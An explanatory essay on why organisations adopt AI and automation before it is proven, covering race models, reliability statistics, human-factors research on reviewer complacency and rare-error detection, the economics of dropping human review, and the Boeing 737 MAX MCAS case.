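# Early adoption of AI in weapons, vehicles, coding and lawmaking, and what happens to human oversight

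## Why organisations adopt AI before it is proven

Early adoption of artificial intelligence (AI) means using an AI system for real work before anyone has measured its error rate in that work well enough to judge whether the rate is acceptable. Armies, carmakers, hospitals, software firms and lawmakers have all done this, usually with the assurance that a person would check the system's output. How far that assurance can be trusted depends on how reliable the system is, what the check consists of, and why the organisation was in a hurry.

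Reliability is how often a system does its task correctly under the conditions in which people use it. Engineers write it as R = 1 − F, where F is the failure rate per mile driven, per scan read or per target identified. A system can do well in tests and badly in use. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives the example of a tool that the medical-software company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and gave physicians too many false alerts to handle. One of the inputs used in training was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing the tool was partly identifying cases that physicians had already begun to treat.

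Human oversight covers any arrangement in which people can notice, stop or correct what an automated system does. Review is the part of oversight in which a person checks individual outputs, before or after they take effect. A human is "in the loop" when nothing happens until a person approves it, as when a program drafts a loan decision that a clerk must sign. A human is "on the loop" when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, like an attendant beside a conveyor belt with a stop button. One system can combine both. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, proposes that armed forces act at once on identifications in which an AI system reports high confidence, send medium-confidence ones to a person, and collect more intelligence on the rest. Whoever sets the confidence thresholds therefore decides how many identifications a person reviews.

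### The pressures

Of the pressures to adopt AI early, governments are most open about the fear that a rival will get ahead. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan says the United States "must aggressively adopt AI within its Armed Forces" to keep its military preeminence. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, quotes this line alongside China's effort to build a world-class military. This reasoning ties the pace of adoption to the rival's progress rather than to test results. Companies reason the same way. Narayanan and Kapoor note that TikTok's success pushed competing social networks to rely more on recommendation algorithms.

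Revenue and promises to investors also encourage early adoption, though less openly. Firms with a product to sell have reason to publish impressive demonstrations before careful measurements. At its developer conference in May 2026, Google launched a new model and a new agent app, and claimed that a team of its AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing with three colleagues in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, objected that the "single prompt" ran to many thousands of lines and that Google had not released the prompt, code or logs, so no outsider could check the claim. Even if the claim was true, a customer who bought because of the demonstration would have been adopting the technology before it was proven.

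Saving on staff is often the main reason to adopt AI. Military planners hope that autonomy will let fewer operators run more drones. Steckler found no sign of this yet in Ukraine, where every unmanned system still needs at least one pilot, many need a crew, and the armed forces trained over 50,000 drone pilots in 2025. The hoped-for saving also conflicts with the promise of human review, because paying someone to check every output thoroughly would use up much of the money saved.

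Organisations also adopt unproven AI because their leaders order it, often with a deadline. In 2023 the Pentagon promised thousands of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, but the effort produced hundreds. Orders can also keep a poor system in service. From 2014 the US Army paired its Apache helicopters with the Shadow, an ageing remotely piloted drone. The Shadow was slow to launch and could not fly in weather that the Apaches could handle, and some units deployed without theirs. The programme still ran until 2025. Steckler, who served in one of the squadrons, writes that the Army named it the top aviation battalion of 2021 partly for persisting with the pairing. The Shadow involved little that people would now call AI, but AI systems enter the same chain of command, in which officers gain by reporting success and have few channels for reporting failure.

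Finally, an organisation has less reason to wait when someone else bears the harm from a failure. Narayanan and Kapoor describe races to the bottom on safety in American garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mines and early aviation. In each case, they argue, companies could shift the consequences of poor safety onto workers and customers, who had no good way to judge the danger beforehand.

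Sometimes an organisation starts using AI without anyone in authority deciding to. Kreps describes "shadow" adoption, in which individual units take up commercial or open-source tools outside formal channels. Her precedent is messaging apps in Ukraine, where soldiers coordinated over WhatsApp and Telegram because it was convenient. The government banned Telegram on state-issued devices in September 2024, warning that Russian forces could use it to track movements.

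### A game between two firms

A game between two firms isolates the pressure that comes from rivals. Each firm either waits for proof or adopts early. In each cell of the table, the first number is the firm's own payoff and the second is its rival's.

| | Rival waits | Rival adopts early |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm waits** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Firm adopts early** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If its rival waits, a firm gets 4 by adopting early and 3 by waiting. If its rival adopts early, the firm gets 1 by adopting early and 0 by waiting. Adopting early is therefore better whatever the rival does, so game theorists call it a dominant strategy. Both firms adopt early and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had waited. This can happen even if neither firm is reckless or misinformed, because a firm that knows both would do better by waiting still loses if it waits alone.

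Now let the law charge every early adopter 2 for the harm it causes.

| | Rival waits | Rival adopts early |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm waits** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Firm adopts early** | 2, 0 | −1, −1 |

If its rival waits, a firm now gets 3 from waiting and 2 from adopting. If its rival adopts, it gets 0 from waiting and −1 from adopting, so waiting is better in both cases. To change firms' behaviour, the charge has to exceed 1, which is what a firm gains by adopting early in either column of the first table. Firms also have to be likely to face the charge. If injured people can trace the harm to the firm only half the time, a liability of 2 has an expected cost of 1, and the firm no longer has a reason to wait. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport, where a crash can be traced to a product fairly directly, with social media, where researchers still dispute what harm recommendation algorithms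 have done.

### *Racing to the Precipice*

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the same problem more fully, for the race to build the first very powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

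Take the case in which no team knows anyone's capability, its own included. Suppose all teams hold safety at s and one of them shaves off a sliver, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of watching a rival win is worth s × e. On the other side, the team would have won one race in n anyway, and it now runs an extra risk of ε in those races, a loss of ε/n. Gain and loss balance at s = µ/(en). If µ is at least as large as en, every team chooses complete safety. With µ set to 1 the formula gives these results:

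| Teams | Enmity | Safety level chosen | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |

More rivals generally make the outcome worse, and so does more hostility between them. A larger µ makes it better, because skill then counts for more and corner-cutting for less. The effect of information surprised Armstrong and colleagues. With two teams, full enmity and µ at 1, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds once each team knows its own capability, and it is also two thirds when all capabilities are public. When they are public, the leading team takes only as much care as its lead allows, which is very little if the runner-up is close. The effect of adding teams is less uniform than the table suggests. When teams know only their own capability and µ is high, extra teams reduce the danger, because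 only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

In this model, unlike in the two-firm game, the winner suffers the disaster along with everyone else, yet it still cuts corners. Making firms pay for harm therefore cannot be the whole remedy when the prize is large enough. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between teams, merging them, and steering research toward methods where taking risks brings little advantage.

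All of this is a theorem about an imagined race, not an empirical finding. Its assumption that one winner takes everything fits few of the cases below. A hospital that buys scan-reading software a year after its neighbour has lost very little. But Armstrong and colleagues say the model extends to other races in which arriving first brings a large advantage, and military planners tend to describe their own situation that way.

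### Why proof takes so long

An organisation that wanted to wait for proof would need to know how long that would take. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still give such a run a 5% chance is roughly 3/n, which is the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule, valid for n above 30, to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths.

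A system that completes 300 trials without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as 1%. If it handles 10,000 cases a day, that would mean 100 errors daily. After 30,000 trials without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 0.01%, which would mean one error a day.

Even these figures make testing look more informative than it is, because they assume that someone would have noticed a failure and that the system tested is the one in use. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises readers who meet a claim of "zero events" to ask how thoroughly anyone looked, and for how long. Kreps reports that developers of Delta, Ukraine's battlefield-data system, pushed updates into the live software within days. When software changes that quickly, an earlier version's clean record is only limited evidence that the current one is reliable.

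Serious but rare failures take a great deal of testing to measure. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how much testing self-driving cars would need. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous cars are no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a single death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night. If the cars did sometimes kill, far more driving would be needed. To estimate a death rate near the human one to within 20%, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years. Safer cars take even longer to prove safe, because they fail less often.

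In a December 2025 post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor to a system-safety mailing list questioned the assumption of only 100 cars. With 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, the 8.8 billion miles would take 14 years, and the 275 million miles a little over five months. But putting that many cars on public roads would amount to adoption, since the drivers and pedestrians around them would already bear whatever risk there is. The quickest way to gather evidence about rare failures is therefore to adopt the technology before that evidence exists. This gives early adopters an argument that is both respectable and convenient, and some have pressed it hard for cars.

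### The argument that adoption is slow

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that organisations adopt AI quickly where mistakes have serious consequences. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as criminal-risk scoring. Most of these still ran on simple regression, a decades-old statistical technique, and none used modern AI methods. They think the main reason is safety. Nobody can foresee every condition a complex model will meet, and regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration hold such products back. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because each round of road testing had to stay small enough to be safe. Headlines overstated the pace of adoption even outside dangerous work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.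 As of April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor had seen no rapid adoption in consequential tasks, even where no regulation prevented it.

They also dispute, in effect, the payoff of 4 in the first table. Among companies developing self-driving cars, they argue, the careful one did best and the careless ones lost licences or left the business. If the market punishes unreliable products quickly, a lone early adopter does not come out ahead and there is no dilemma. The disagreement is mainly about whether errors become visible soon enough, and clearly enough, to hurt the adopter. In transport they often do, but where a mistake surfaces years later, or nobody can tell which system made it, the original payoffs still apply.

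Steckler reaches a similar conclusion about armed forces, which Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude. He lists eight barriers to the spread of military AI: technical problems, cultural inertia, bureaucracy, politics, industrial capacity, testing, integration into units, and oversight. The US Army took twelve years to replace its fitness test. In 2012 the Navy ordered the Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, on an urgent request, but did not clear it for operations until 2019. In 2024, during fighting with Yemen's Houthis, the captain of an American warship put off installing an AI-based update because he was unsure about using it in combat.

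Steckler wants to lower most of these barriers but keep testing and oversight in a modernised form. History supports keeping them. The United States rushed the B-29 bomber into production during the Second World War before testing was complete, and lost more of the aircraft to engine trouble than to enemy fire. Governments can also remove such barriers quickly. Ukraine, at war with Russia, cut its approval time for unmanned systems from between one and two years to as little as two weeks. In May 2025, without a comparable emergency, the Pentagon cut the staff of its testing office by nearly 74% and its budget by 80%.

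The slow-adoption argument is strong on how fast AI spreads through whole industries and armies. It is weaker as an answer to early adoption, because whether adoption is early depends on how much evidence an organisation has, not on how long it takes. An organisation can spend ten years on a purchase and still not know the system's error rate on the day it switches it on. Adoption can also be slow on average but fast in particular places. In their newsletter, Kapoor and Narayanan attribute the delay to the need to build products, change how organisations work and satisfy regulators. Software that fits into work people already do on a screen avoids much of this, and Steckler accepts that software-only tools are simpler to build and scale than drones. Kreps found that some military software of this kind was in use within months or even weeks of becoming technically feasible. India deployed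 Akashteer, an AI-powered air-defence network, in 2024, before it had finished writing the procedures for its use.

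## What experiments show about people who check machines

Early adopters rely on the person who checks the output to make up for missing evidence. Psychologists have studied people in such jobs since the 1940s, and many of their experiments suggest that the job does not get easier as the system improves and makes fewer mistakes. People tend to catch a smaller share of mistakes when mistakes are rare, or when they have grown used to a machine that behaves the same way every day.

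### Bainbridge's argument

The best-known explanation comes from industrial control rooms. Bainbridge (1983) starts *Ironies of Automation* by observing that designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to the operator. The operator usually has to watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong.

Taking over from a machine requires skill, and skill fades without practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, in a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes it swing above and below the target. Someone who has only watched for years may have become a beginner again, which researchers call deskilling. The watcher also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant. Operators who ran plants by hand often came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who steps in during an emergency has no time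 for that. Emergencies also tend to require unusual actions, so the operator needs more skill than on an ordinary day. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire.

Monitoring is harder than it looks, because people can keep their attention on a display for only about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. A plant therefore needs an automatic alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

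Bainbridge last considered whether an operator can judge a computer's decisions. A plant installs a computer to make certain decisions better than the operator can, often by weighing more factors in less time. The operator then cannot check in real time whether the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. But if human judgement was too poor to make the decision, it may also be too poor to assess it. Bainbridge concluded that the operator's monitoring task was impossible.

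That conclusion holds best for fast decisions with no obvious right answer. Other results are much easier to check than to produce. For example, a clerk who could never have found a duplicated payment among 50,000 can confirm it in a minute once a program flags it. Remedies are also possible, but they cost money. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for part of each shift, or practise on simulators. She noted that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely practise.

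### Watching for faults

The half-hour limit comes from the work of Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist who studied why radar operators missed signals during the Second World War. In his clock test, people watched a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps for up to two hours, and pressed a key whenever it jumped a double step. They began to miss more jumps within the first half hour. Psychologists call this fall in detection the vigilance decrement.

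The test is a good model for a human on the loop, but a poorer one for someone reading a document. A double step is over in a moment, and a person whose attention lapses then can't go back to check it. In medical screening, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, the image stays in view until the expert decides to move on.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested people who, unlike Mackworth's watchers, had a machine helping them. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a computer for four half-hour sessions. Each person steered and managed the fuel by hand while software looked for faults in the aircraft's systems, and the person was supposed to catch any faults the software missed. The software's reliability stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and switched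 between the two every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people whose software had constant reliability were substantially worse than the others at noticing its failures.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) is an earlier report on an experiment of this kind, with 24 adults. A fault occurred when the pointer on one of four dials drifted off centre, and there were 16 faults in every ten minutes. The better software caught 14 of them and the worse caught 9, and the person had ten seconds to spot each of the rest. People whose software varied in reliability were soon spotting more than 80% of the faults it missed, while those whose software was constant continued to spot a low proportion. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the software off. The people who had used constant software then improved, but did not catch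 up with the others.

How well people watched the software depended on whether it behaved the same way throughout. Whether the constant software caught 14 faults or 9 made no significant difference, though with so few participants the study could easily have missed a moderate one. The results therefore do not quite show that better automation is harder to check. Even the better version failed twice every ten minutes, far more often than an airline would accept. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency could still cause trouble with software that was 99% reliable or better, but they did not test this.

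The participants were also busy, and the researchers had told them to concentrate on steering and fuel. When people in the 1993 study only had to watch for faults, they detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the software was. An employer could therefore keep people alert, at least for half-hour sessions, by giving them no other work, but this would use up much of the saving on staff.

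Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's wrong recommendation over other evidence and act on it, or to miss a fault because the machine did not report it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the research, found that it affects experts as well as beginners, and teams as well as individuals, and that neither training nor instructions prevent it. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, applies the idea to armed forces and argues that putting a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security. Kahn still thinks armed forces could manage the problem better than companies do, because they control how their people test, train and operate. If the review is right about training, her case for it looks optimistic.

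### Looking for rare errors

Most reviewers of AI output work more like baggage screeners than radar operators, because the item stays in front of them and they decide when to stop looking. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) studied this kind of work in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*. They had people look for a picture of a tool in cluttered images made of overlapping, half-transparent photographs. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to the figures in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Researchers call this rise in the share of missed targets the prevalence effect.

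When targets are rare, a person can miss a larger share of them but fewer in total. Someone who checks 1,000 images, half of them with targets, and misses 7% of the targets overlooks 35. If only ten of the images have targets, missing 30% means overlooking three. Similarly, if an AI system makes fewer errors over the same amount of work, the reviewer will usually let fewer through, even while catching a smaller proportion of them.

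The effect also appears outside the laboratory. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe compared how specialists read the same breast X-rays in two settings. The trade-press article *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that the readers missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic, where cancers are rare, and 12% in a test where cancers were common. Extreme rarity seems to make people miss even more. Stephen Mitroff's analysis of a baggage-screening game, summarised in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, found that players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

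Psychologists separate two reasons why someone might miss a target, and which one applies affects what an employer could do about it. The person may have low sensitivity, meaning they have trouble telling targets from everything else, or a strict criterion, meaning they want a lot of evidence before reporting a target. A screener with good eyesight and a very strict criterion will miss many knives but raise few false alarms. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion became much stricter, by 1.8 standard deviations on average, but their sensitivity did not change reliably. In other words, they could still see the target but were readier to say that nothing was there. Professionals' criterion shifted about as much as novices'.

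Fleck and Mitroff (2007) argued that many misses happen because people respond too quickly, not because they fail to see the target. When targets are rare, people get into a rhythm of answering "absent" and sometimes realise a moment too late that they saw one. In the experiment, people who could correct their last answer caught many of these mistakes. This is encouraging for desk review, where people can usually go back, but less so for approving a strike or a payment that takes effect at once.

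Laboratory studies may also exaggerate the effect. In many of them, people find out after every trial whether they were right, so they learn quickly that targets are rare. Caruso and colleagues found a considerably larger shift in studies with this feedback than in those without it. Someone reviewing AI output often never learns what they missed. In some related tasks, people who get no feedback shift in the opposite direction, counting borderline cases as targets once clear ones become scarce. A document reviewer who did this would object to more trivial faults. The smaller studies also tended to report larger effects, which suggests publication bias. Most of the experiments on rare targets used rates between 2% and 5%, so they provide little evidence about a system that errs once in 10,000 cases.

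### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Unlike these experiments, Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* varied the quality of an AI system that gives advice. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through an online platform at their usual rates. Each recruiter read 44 job applications and decided whom to interview for a programming post, judging only by mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua had built the applications from the records of real people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so he knew each candidate's mathematical ability. Recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

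Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with an algorithm that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always. They knew how accurate their algorithm was and had eight practice applications with feedback. Only the last 32 applications counted. After dropping 19 recruiters who failed an attention check, he had 5,184 decisions to analyse.

Recruiters with either algorithm did better on average than recruiters with none, and those with perfect predictions did best. But recruiters with the 75% algorithm outperformed those with the 85% one, spent more time on each application and followed the algorithm's advice less often. The difference in performance was statistically significant when Dell'Acqua scored decisions on a ten-point scale that accounted for the recruiters' confidence. Recruiters with the 75% algorithm also got more decisions right, but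 that difference was not significant.

Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, as quoted in Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* (2024), says that recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment made worse decisions with the good AI than with no AI at all. Dell'Acqua's own results contradict this. They support a narrower claim, that an employer who buys a better algorithm may gain less than its accuracy suggests, and may even lose a little.

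Experienced recruiters, who were more inclined to trust their own judgement, accounted for most of the worse algorithm's advantage. Trusting their own judgement hurt them when the predictions were perfect, because they were wrong whenever they disagreed. Independent judgement therefore helps a reviewer only if the reviewer is sometimes right when the machine is wrong.

Dell’Acqua explains the result with a model in which nobody is lazy or irrational. A machine gives each candidate a score s between 0 and 1, and a number a measures how precise the machine is. At a = 1 the score is pure noise, and as a grows it becomes a perfect guide. If half of all candidates are good, the chance that a candidate with score s is good is

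s^(a−1) / [s^(a−1) + (1−s)^(a−1)].

The recruiter can follow the score, or can study the application and always get the answer right at a cost C, where a correct decision is worth 1. Studying is worthwhile only if the risk of a wrong decision is greater than C. So the recruiter studies the doubtful cases and waves the clear ones through. With C set at 0.1, his formulas give these results:

| Precision a | Machine alone is wrong | Recruiter studies | Final decision is wrong |
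|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% of cases | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 80% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 41% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 10% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.03% |

When the machine's accuracy improves from 75% to 87.5%, close to the accuracies of the two algorithms in the experiment, the final decisions get worse because the recruiter stops studying about half of the cases they used to study. With further improvement, the decisions get better again. The zero in the top row depends on the assumption that a careful recruiter never errs. If recruiters were fallible, a useless machine would not lead to perfect decisions, but Dell'Acqua argues that the same tension between precision and effort would remain.

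In every row below the first, the person and the machine together make fewer mistakes than the machine would alone, so the model does not support removing the reviewer. Tests of a system on its own can still be misleading, because the people around it will change how they work once they learn how good it is.

All of this evidence concerns simple outputs, such as a dial reading, a marked image or a recommendation about one candidate. A large language model, the kind of AI that writes text and code, produces longer output with many statements, any of which might be wrong. The reviewer can sometimes follow the reasoning and see where it breaks down, which a bare score does not allow. But reading closely takes much longer than glancing at a dial, so reviewers are more tempted to skip it. The percentages in these experiments do not carry over directly to reviewing a language model's output.

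### When review stops paying

An employer faces the same choice as Dell’Acqua's recruiter, but over thousands of items. Let p be the system's error rate, d the share of errors that a reviewer catches, L the loss from an error that gets through, and c the cost of one review. On average a review prevents a loss of p × d × L. It pays for itself when

p × d × L > c, or equivalently when p > c / (d × L).

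Suppose, for illustration, that a review costs $50 and catches half of all errors, and that each missed error causes a loss of $5,000. Review then saves more than it costs as long as the system errs in more than 2% of cases. Below that rate, a firm that considers only money will stop reviewing, even though errors still occur.

If the firm bears only $1,000 of the loss and its customers bear the rest, the threshold rises to 10%. At an error rate of 5%, a $50 review prevents an average loss of $125, but only $25 of that would have fallen on the firm. So at error rates between 2% and 10%, the firm saves money by dropping the review, even though the review would save the firm and its customers money overall.

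A firm may also keep the reviewer but shorten the review. Suppose a quick glance costs $5 and catches 20% of errors. The careful $50 review gives the better return when the system errs in more than 3% of cases. The glance gives the better return when the error rate is between 0.5% and 3%, and below 0.5% it is no longer worth its cost. A firm that uses the glance can truthfully tell customers that a person looks at every item, although that person misses four out of five errors.

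Falling error rates do not guarantee less harm, because cheap output encourages more of it. Compare a firm before and after it adopts a better system:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Error rate | 5% | 1% |
| Errors made | 50 | 100 |
| Share caught in review | 80% | 50% |
| Errors let through | 10 | 50 |

Although the system has become five times as reliable, five times as many errors reach the public. Review also no longer saves money. Reading 10,000 items costs $500,000 and prevents $250,000 in losses, so a firm that counts only money would stop reviewing and let all 100 errors through.

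Whether the public is worse off depends on whether people would have produced the other 9,000 items without the new system. If they would have produced them at the old standard, 100 errors would have reached the public instead of 50, so the new system has halved the harm. If nobody would have produced them, the new system has added 40 errors, which have to be weighed against the value of the extra items.

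The formula leaves out the damage reviewers do when they change correct outputs. Suppose a reviewer wrongly overturns 1% of correct outputs, at $5,000 each. If the system errs 1% of the time, these wrong changes cost about $50 per item, while the errors caught save only $25, so review does more harm than good even if it is free. Kahn describes how the US Navy reached this conclusion about launching F/A-18 fighters by catapult from aircraft carriers. Pilots keep their hands off the control stick during launch because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably and manual corrections make a crash more likely.

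Another weakness is the assumption that errors are scattered evenly, when in software they often cluster. An update might put the same mistake into 100 of 10,000 items overnight. Finding one of them is worth far more than $5,000, because the firm can search for the other 99. A reviewer who reads a random 500 items, and recognises the mistake half the time, has about a 92% chance of finding at least one. Reading 500 items costs $25,000, compared with $500,000 for all 10,000. But if the reviewer does not know that this kind of output is wrong, all 100 mistakes will get through, whatever share of errors the reviewer catches on average.

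Programs can also do some of the checking. If a program can do a check for $1 and catch half the errors, the check is worth its cost as long as the error rate is at least 0.04%. Programs can add up the figures in an invoice or confirm that a cited document exists, and repetition does not make them less accurate. They are less useful for deciding whether a conclusion follows from its evidence. The errors left for a person to find are therefore rarer and harder to recognise. Bainbridge saw the same thing in control rooms, where taking away the easy parts of the operator's work could make the difficult parts harder.

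## The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX, a short- and medium-haul airliner, began carrying passengers in May 2017. By March 2019 two had crashed, killing all 346 people on board. On both flights, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) kept pushing the nose down because a sensor was sending it a wrong reading. MCAS was an older kind of automation, not AI. It applied fixed rules to a few measurements, and in both crashes it did what those rules required. For safety, Boeing relied on pilots to correct the software if it misbehaved, and on certification engineers, many of them on its own payroll, to catch design errors before the aircraft entered service.

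### Competition with Airbus

In December 2010 Boeing's European rival Airbus launched the A320neo, an existing airliner with new engines that promised up to 15% better fuel efficiency. A month later, the head of Boeing's airliner division told employees that he saw no compelling business case for putting new engines on the 737, and that an entirely new aircraft was probably the right answer. In spring 2011 the chief executive of American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, telephoned Boeing's chief executive. American was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. Boeing gave up the new design and put new engines on the 737, as the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure recounts in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). An industry analyst estimated at the time that updating the 737 this way would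 cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new aircraft.

Airlines also wanted to avoid retraining their pilots. If the MAX flew enough like the previous 737, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, would let pilots switch to it without simulator training. Boeing made this a design objective. Under a December 2011 contract, it would owe Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest eventually had 200 aircraft on firm order and options on 191 more, so the clause could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

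The training goal gave Boeing a reason to avoid safety features that pilots would have to learn. In 2013 an engineer proposed a computed airspeed display, already in use on the larger 787, which pilots could compare with the measured speed. Managers rejected it because of the cost and because it might have led to simulator training. That June, employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to the existing Speed Trim system. According to the minutes, calling it a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". In 2012 Boeing had also cut 2,000 hours from the tests that check whether a change to the electronics has broken something that used to work.

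### How MCAS worked and how it grew

The new engines were larger than the old ones and sat in a different position, which changed how the aircraft handled. In tight, high-speed turns, the aircraft risked breaking FAA handling rules. Boeing addressed this with software that moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail that tilts the nose up or down.

MCAS took its main input from a vane on the side of the fuselage that measures the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If that angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. When the vane registered a high angle with the flaps up and the autopilot off, MCAS turned the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second to bring the nose down. A pilot could stop and reverse the movement with a switch on the control column, but this also reset the software. If the vane still registered a high angle five seconds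 later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

The aircraft had two of these vanes, one on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a single faulty vane could make MCAS push the nose down in normal flight.

Boeing first designed MCAS to act only at high speed. Flight tests then showed that the aircraft also behaved unacceptably near the stall at low speed, so in March 2016 Boeing extended the software to cover it. The maximum stabiliser movement per activation rose from about 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so a false activation would have ended by itself after a little over two seconds in the first version but could last more than nine in the new one.

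The FAA set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel with NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, to examine how it had certified the flight controls. The panel's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found no documented safety analysis of any version of MCAS that acted at low speed. Boeing's engineers had considered high speed the critical case and saw no need to repeat the analysis for low speed. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer who approved the change, later told congressional staff that he had not known MCAS depended on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

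The arithmetic in the safety case was also generous. Boeing classed a false activation as "hazardous", a category in which the chance of failure has to stay below one in ten million per flight hour. It multiplied the chance of a system failure, p, by a one-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in certain flight conditions:

p × 0.001 ≤ 0.0000001, so p ≤ 0.0001.

The system itself could then fail once in 10,000 hours and still meet the target. The Joint Authorities Technical Review called this an unusual way to show compliance, because the one-in-1,000 figure was meant for choosing which flight tests to run. Both crashes began in the first minutes of ordinary flights.

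Within hours of approving the low-speed version of MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA to remove the system from the manual that tells pilots how the aircraft works. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. Most pilots then flew the MAX without knowing that MCAS existed.

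### The four-second assumption

Boeing assumed that a pilot would need one second to notice a false activation and three more to react. At 0.27 degrees per second, the stabiliser would move 1.08 degrees in that time, which should have been easy to overcome. But in November 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, and described the result as "catastrophic". Ten seconds is long enough for the low-speed version to move the stabiliser its full 2.5 degrees. Boeing recorded the test result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The House committee found no sign that Boeing ever told the FAA, airlines or pilots about it. Boeing replied that no rule required it to share those documents with the FAA.

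The four seconds came from FAA guidance for test flights, which told test pilots to wait three seconds after noticing a fault before correcting it. Manufacturers came to assume that any airline pilot would respond that quickly. The Joint Authorities Technical Review could find no studies to support this assumption. A NASA study of working airline pilots had found much longer response times, even to events they were expecting, and in FAA studies some private pilots took minutes. The three-second figure dated back at least to 1968, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. The panel doubted that crews still watch so closely now that autopilots rarely fail. This doubt is consistent with the laboratory evidence on complacency.

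A test pilot also knows which fault is coming, while an airline pilot has to work out what is wrong. A bad angle-of-attack reading makes that harder because it affects other instruments too. It can set off airspeed and altitude warnings and the stick shaker, a device that rattles the control column to warn of a stall. Boeing's analysis of a false MCAS activation did not properly account for these distractions, and nobody designed a test of how crews would cope. Boeing also concluded that several false activations would be no worse than one, because it assumed pilots would fully undo each one before the next began.

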